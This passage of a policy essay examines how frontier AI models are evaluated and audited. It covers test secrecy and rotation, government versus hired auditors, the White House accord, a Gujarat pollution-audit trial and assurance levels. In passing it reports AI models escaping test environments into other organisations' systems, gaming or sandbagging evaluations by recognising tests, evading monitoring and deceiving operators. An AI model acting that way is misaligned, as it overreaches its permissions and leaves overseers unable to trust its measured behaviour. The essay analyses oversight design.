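The third is that such a limit would encourage more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training, and that it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. A rule that led companies to use more of these environments could reduce the measured risk while increasing the actual risk.

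Kaplan would track loss alongside a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) similarly wants to know how much model development work AI does and whether monitoring is improving. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds a measure of how companies divide their computing power.

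Several measures are harder to game than one, and a capability score would have caught o3. But the score depends on benchmarks that become less useful over time, and a model that recognises tests could do misleadingly well or badly on the monitoring tests. Pachocki had also suggested using other measurements alongside loss, so the two companies' positions are closer than the headlines imply. Loss seems most useful as an early trigger for further testing. After an unexpected fall, a developer would know to examine its next model more closely, and a company would have less reason to disguise the fall if the only consequence were more tests.

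Anthropic has also adopted a limit that does not rely on a score. On the same day as OpenAI's statement, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. A waiting period can't become saturated as a test can, though somebody still has to decide which models count as frontier.

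### What the remedies cost

Keeping a test's questions secret makes it harder for developers to train on them, but it also makes the test's mistakes harder to find. Researchers could find the errors in MMLU because they could read the questions. Secrecy is also hard to keep. When a model runs on its developer's computers, every question is sent there, and the evaluator has to trust the developer not to save them. As a compromise, evaluators can publish old questions when new ones replace them. They can also say what they are leaving out. When Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

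Rotating the questions limits how long a leak is useful, as with the version of ExploitBench built from the previous three months' vulnerabilities. But it also makes scores harder to compare, because a lower score may mean a weaker model or a harder set of questions. Evaluators can estimate the difference in difficulty by running both sets on the same models. If ten models each attempted 40 old tasks and 40 new ones, and succeeded about half the time, the estimate's margin of error would be about seven percentage points. A regulator that moved a 50% threshold to the new test would need to add that error to its safety margin. It would also have to keep paying for new tasks, which would be expensive if each set takes five months to build.

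Surprise tests make it harder for a developer to prepare for the evaluator. A regulator could buy an ordinary account and test the public version of a model without telling the developer, much as the West Virginia researchers tested Volkswagen's cars on the road. But the regulator could test the model only after release and with its safeguards on, so it would learn more about everyday behaviour than about maximum ability. The developer could also object that it had no chance to check the setup. Publishing the method and logs afterwards would partly answer this objection, but it would also make the next surprise test easier to recognise.

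OpenAI's experiment suggests another check, which is to give a model the same tasks under different descriptions and treat a gap in its scores as a warning. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between scores of 10% and 16%, an evaluator would need about 490 independent items under each description, far more than the 40 hospital tasks.

Gasser and colleagues want every major benchmark to have an expiry date, so that someone has to decide whether the test still works. A date fixed in advance is easy for developers to plan around, but it may come too late. If a test instead expired once leading models passed 90% of it, Zero Energy would have expired after its first use. Either way, the series of comparable results ends unless the evaluators have a successor ready to run alongside the old test.

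The most promising remedy is to set the procedure in law and let the test change. A law could require evaluators to use tasks that the best existing model fails at least half the time, run each task a set number of times, and record costs as well as successes. AISI's move from The Last Ones to Zero Energy shows how this might work, since both ranges test whether a model can take over a company's network on its own. The procedure can be public even when the tasks are not, so this approach need not make evaluations less open.

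Changing the test does make scores harder to compare. Completing half the attempts on The Last Ones is a much smaller achievement than completing half on Zero Energy, so a 50% threshold would mean something different each time the test changed. Regulators could instead express the threshold in fixed terms, such as the time a professional would need or the quality of the defences the model can defeat. But they would then have to pay professionals to attempt every new range, and developers would know what the rule was meant to prevent but not exactly which score would break it.

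## Who runs the tests and who judges the results

A law that fixes the procedure but lets the test change gives considerable power to whoever chooses the test. A developer might choose one it expects to pass, and a government might withhold an awkward result. The four main candidates for choosing the test are the developer, a government institute, a private body licensed by the government, and an auditor hired by the developer.

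| | Developer | Government institute | Licensed private body | Hired auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Complete | What the law requires or the developer offers | Set by the licensing law | Set by contract |
| Expertise | Knows the model best | Can use classified knowledge of weapons and hacking | Depends on the licence standard | Depends on whom the developer picks |
| Speed | Can test during training | Depends on staff numbers | Depends on how many bodies have licences | Weeks or months |
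| Secrecy | Developer decides what to publish | Can protect secrets, but also hide results | The law can require a public summary | The contract may limit publication |
| Who pays | Developer | Taxpayers | Developer, government or a levy | Developer |
| Who can overrule the result | Company management | Ministers or the president | The regulator, then perhaps a court | Company management |

Many systems combine developers' own tests with independent evaluation. Developers that sign the EU Code, for example, test their own models but must also bring in independent evaluators if they can find qualified ones, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a detailed proposal for outside audits.

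### Developers and governments

Developers usually learn about problems first. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta have disclosed their own incidents. An outside tester might never have seen these events, but the public knows about them only because the companies reported them.

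Some companies have internal audit teams that work separately from the staff who build the products. Brundage and colleagues don't consider such a team independent enough to reassure outsiders, since it still works for the company that wants to sell the model.

A government institute has no product to sell, and it can use classified information that a private tester can't. In October 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed federal safety standards with continuous testing by both government and private groups. An aide told Roll Call that testing for help with biological or nuclear weapons might need national security experts, while private testers might be well suited to checking whether agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). This division makes sense because private groups can study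 deception without knowing how to build weapons.

Institutes differ greatly in size. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. Its American counterpart gets $10 million, about an eighth as much. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an audit lasting several months costs $1 million or more, so the entire US budget would pay for ten at most.

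The SAFE draft would place evaluators inside companies, where they would not have to wait for a developer to send them a model. But the government would need enough experts for every frontier company, and it would have to compete with those companies to hire them.

### The independence of the US testing centre

The American centre is part of the Commerce Department. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November 2026, the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two anonymous former officials.

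A month earlier, the news site The Information had reported a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the three would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. About six months before, the Commerce Secretary had invited the adviser and the director to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI.

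Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Neither report contains evidence that anyone has changed a result. But the centre has stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether results had been changed. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped.

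The testing centre was never well protected from politics. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now filling in. The centre's staff also have no way to disagree in public comparable to Barr's at the Federal Reserve, where he could vote against the stress test reforms and publish his reasons.

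Secrecy makes this worse. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups asked the president to publish the government's framework for reviewing frontier models. The government has good reason to hide the test questions, but much less to hide who sees the results and what those people may do with them. ABC News points to car safety, where federal researchers crash-test cars, publish the data and set national standards.

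### Licensed bodies

Under the MONITOR and FRONTIER proposals, private organisations approved by the government would do much of the assessment. They could hire faster than a ministry and pay more. The government would check that they were competent and could revoke the licence of any that did bad work.

But a licence doesn't determine who picks the evaluator. If one licensed body were known to be lenient, every developer would have a reason to choose it. The regulator could prevent this by assigning evaluators itself. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" that could inspect audits and revoke an auditor's accreditation. They model it on the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies.

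There may not yet be enough evaluators to license. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating frontier AI safety at specialist non-profits and government institutes. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. In December 2025, eight organisations founded a forum to agree on common standards, including disclosure of conflicts of interest. If a law required every frontier model to pass a licensed assessment next year, the regulator would have to accept inexperienced evaluators or make models wait for assessment.

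The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a draft from June, put independent verification and whistleblower protection under the same heading. The two complement each other because an evaluator can examine only what it knows about, and an employee may know what the company has left out.

The argument over whether to require outside assessment predates these bills. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) supported requiring it where the risk warranted it, as a check on false claims. Companies and trade groups had told NTIA during its consultation that audits lacked agreed standards and would burden small firms, and the US Chamber of Commerce put the cost of an audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars. NTIA thought the costs were manageable. For instance, an auditor could run specific queries on a company's data without receiving all of it.

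### The White House accord

The largest American experiment with hired auditors is about to start. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord on frontier models. Mascellino describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and afterwards.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
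3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems get fixed.

None of the layers involves publishing the audit or holding back a model that does badly. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, though the president called it morally binding.

It is unclear what the auditors will examine. In Mascellino's account they check the company's controls, whereas The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that they will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. Checking controls mostly involves reading records and testing procedures. Assessing whether the systems work as intended requires extensive testing of the models, and even a perfect result would not show that the designers'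 intentions were safe.

The accord originally had no dates. In December, the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on a timetable with the administration's SI Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form its internal team and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

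An auditor hired in December may therefore have to wait a month for the standards it is supposed to check, which the company will write. Audits have no completion deadline. Faisal (2026) adds in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there are no clear penalties for missing a date and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls must cover. The companies will communicate with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

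The accord could still matter in a lawsuit, because a board that has received a written warning from an auditor will find it harder to claim that it didn't know. But a company that picks its auditor, pays the fee and controls what the public sees has several ways to avoid such a warning. In a September letter to senators, ARI and its allies objected that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

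### What happens when the audited company pays

The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, plants with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor, who measured their air and water pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. By 2009, the regulator, the plants and the auditors agreed that the reports were unreliable.

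Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a randomised trial with the regulator in 2009 and 2010, described in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013). Of 473 plants, 240 kept the old system and 233 got auditors who were assigned at random and paid from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the readings, and in the second year auditors earned a bonus for accuracy. The figures below come from *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that tests anti-poverty policies.

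| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Random auditor, paid from a central fund |
|---|---|---|
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements | None used to check the auditor | 20% of readings |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

Because a full audit cost about 40,000 rupees, many auditors on the old fee probably skipped some measurements. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. They placed nearly three-quarters of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, but repeat measurements found only 19% there.

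Under the new system, reported pollution was 50% to 70% higher, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they were more honest under the new one, so the improvement is hard to attribute to better auditors.

The plants' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to a later J-PAL article, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of action by the regulator, made the biggest cuts. In 2015, the state began assigning auditors at random everywhere.

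A second part of the trial raised government inspections from about two a year to four. Inspectors found more violations, but in the preliminary analysis pollution did not fall significantly. Duflo and colleagues think this was because there were still several steps between an inspection and a penalty. Similarly, more government testing may do little for AI safety if the results seldom lead to action.

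The trial has limits as a guide to AI. It changed several things at once, so we can't tell whether random assignment, the central fund, the repeat measurements or the bonus mattered most. Pollution is also easier to check than an AI company's safety, because a second engineer can take another sample with the same equipment. An AI regulator could repeat a fifth of an auditor's benchmark runs, but would find it much harder to repeat a judgement about whether staff take safety seriously. The Gujarat regulator could also enforce its rules, and in the year before the trial it had temporarily cut off water or electricity to almost 10% of the plants. Honest auditors under the White House accord would have no such authority behind them.

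Still, the basic conflict of interest is the same, and AI evaluators have an extra reason to be lenient. They often need the developer's permission to test its next model, so they could lose access as well as income if they write a harsh report. The risk of losing access can affect even evaluators who take no fee. METR was unpaid for its study of Anthropic, but it needed the company's data and published its findings with the company's redactions.

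Brundage and colleagues suggest protections including waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, public registers of financial ties, and a ban on lead auditors owning shares in the company they audit. Other industries also limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. That limit would be difficult to meet with so few frontier developers. An auditor paid equally by the six companies in the accord, and by no one else, would get about 17% of its income from each.

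The auditor's fee could instead come from insurers, an industry levy or a fund run by the regulator. Insurers want an accurate estimate of risk because they pay when it is wrong. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one model, since there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. The Gujarat results seem reason enough to try a central fund with random assignment of auditors first. Publishing the fees would also help, because a fee well below the cost of the work suggests that the auditor isn't doing the work.

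### Levels of assurance

An "independent audit" might mean three weeks of sending questions to a model or several years with access to everything a company does. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such audits. The level describes how confident the auditor can be in the conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

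| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, some internal documents | Hidden abilities, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more | Some of the model's inner workings, test logs, decision records, staff interviews | Problems in areas it did not sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
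| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, any process or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At the first level, an auditor might conclude that in three weeks of work it found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At the second, it might repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that managers followed the release procedure. At the third, it could say that the company had carried out no large undisclosed training runs. The fourth level is meant for cases where the company may be actively trying to cheat, such as under a treaty between the US and China.

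Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought the third might be possible by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027, if serious investment began soon. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, and those organisations would benefit from more audits. Other people should therefore check the cost estimates, which are also very uncertain.

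As reported, the White House accord sets no minimum level on this scale, so a company could apparently meet the December deadline by signing a contract for an AAL-1 audit of one model. METR's eleven-week study at Anthropic, which drew on staff interviews and internal data, looks closer to AAL-2, although METR was measuring the pace of research and did not audit the whole company.

An audit also goes out of date when the developer changes the model. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them changes. Things that change slowly, such as management and safety culture, might need a review once or twice a year, while software could monitor the model's behaviour continuously.

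### Whether two testers get the same result

A standing framework with several testers works only if the verdict doesn't depend on which of them runs the test. In 2024, nine countries and the European Commission formed an international network of AI safety institutes, partly to run joint tests. The first joint test used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and in its summary that November, the US government warned that seemingly small differences in method could change the results for the same model.

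In July 2025, eight of those countries and the Commission, but not the US, announced a joint evaluation of AI agents. Agents are harder to test consistently than chatbots because the tools, the time limit and the number of attempts can all affect the result. Brundage and colleagues describe public reporting on government assessments as uncommon and limited, though the UK's institute publishes more than most. The joint work is therefore better evidence that testers can disagree than of how much they usually disagree.

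Chance alone can produce a large gap between two institutes' scores. Suppose each chooses its own 40 practice break-ins from the same large collection, and the model's true success rate is 42.5%. Even with identical methods, their scores could easily differ by up to 22 percentage points. To reduce that to five points, each would need about 750 tasks. If both used the same tasks, task choice would no longer contribute to the gap, and any large gap that remained after enough runs would point to a difference in method.

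Unplanned comparisons are less useful. The UK's institute and the firm Irregular both tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. The model broke into the institute's hardest network in every run it completed, but solved none of Irregular's Elite challenges. The tasks were different, so these results don't mean that either tester made a mistake. But a legal threshold defined only as "able to carry out advanced cyberattacks" might still have led them to opposite verdicts.

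In the Gujarat trial, the engineers who checked the auditors used the same equipment and a standard procedure, and returned soon after the first visit. Similarly, a second AI institute could run a sample of the same tasks on the same version of the model, without seeing the first institute's scores. Regulators could then add the typical difference between the two institutes' scores to the safety margin.

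### Measuring and deciding

Even when every tester agrees on a result, someone still has to decide what to do about it. Leicht wants evaluators to finish with a recommendation, and Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to include recommendations. Evaluators have seen the confidential evidence and know the weak points of their test, whereas an official who receives only a score may misread it. A public recommendation, like Apollo Research's on Claude Opus 4, is also hard to ignore quietly.

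On the other side, whether to release a model depends partly on values, and evaluators have no special authority over those. In the hospital example, a 17% chance of danger would justify restriction for a regulator who thinks a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, but not for one who thinks it only three times as bad. The decision must also weigh benefits that a test of dangerous abilities doesn't measure, such as hospitals using the model to find weaknesses in their own defences. Voters can remove a minister who gets this wrong, and a company can challenge a regulator in court, but neither can do much about a private evaluator.

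Evaluators can come under pressure even when they only measure and someone else makes the decision. In Gujarat, auditors had no power to punish anyone, but they falsified readings because the regulator could use those readings to impose penalties. Limiting evaluators to measurement might also reduce this pressure, but their measurements still need protection whenever a decision depends on them.

Evaluators can advise without taking over the decision if they state the value judgement behind their advice. For the hospital model, the evaluator could report the 17% and recommend restricting the model if a miss is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. An accountable authority would then decide how much worse a miss is. It could overrule the recommendation if it gave written reasons, but it could edit the evaluator's findings only to remove dangerous details.

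This would also help with a body exposed to political pressure, such as the US testing centre. The White House could still let a worrying model go ahead, but the centre's findings would be on the record when it did. Timing matters now that Anthropic is a listed company, because if an evaluator published a warning on Monday and the authority rejected it on Friday, investors could lose billions in between. It may be best to publish the findings and the decision together, by a deadline the authority can't extend.
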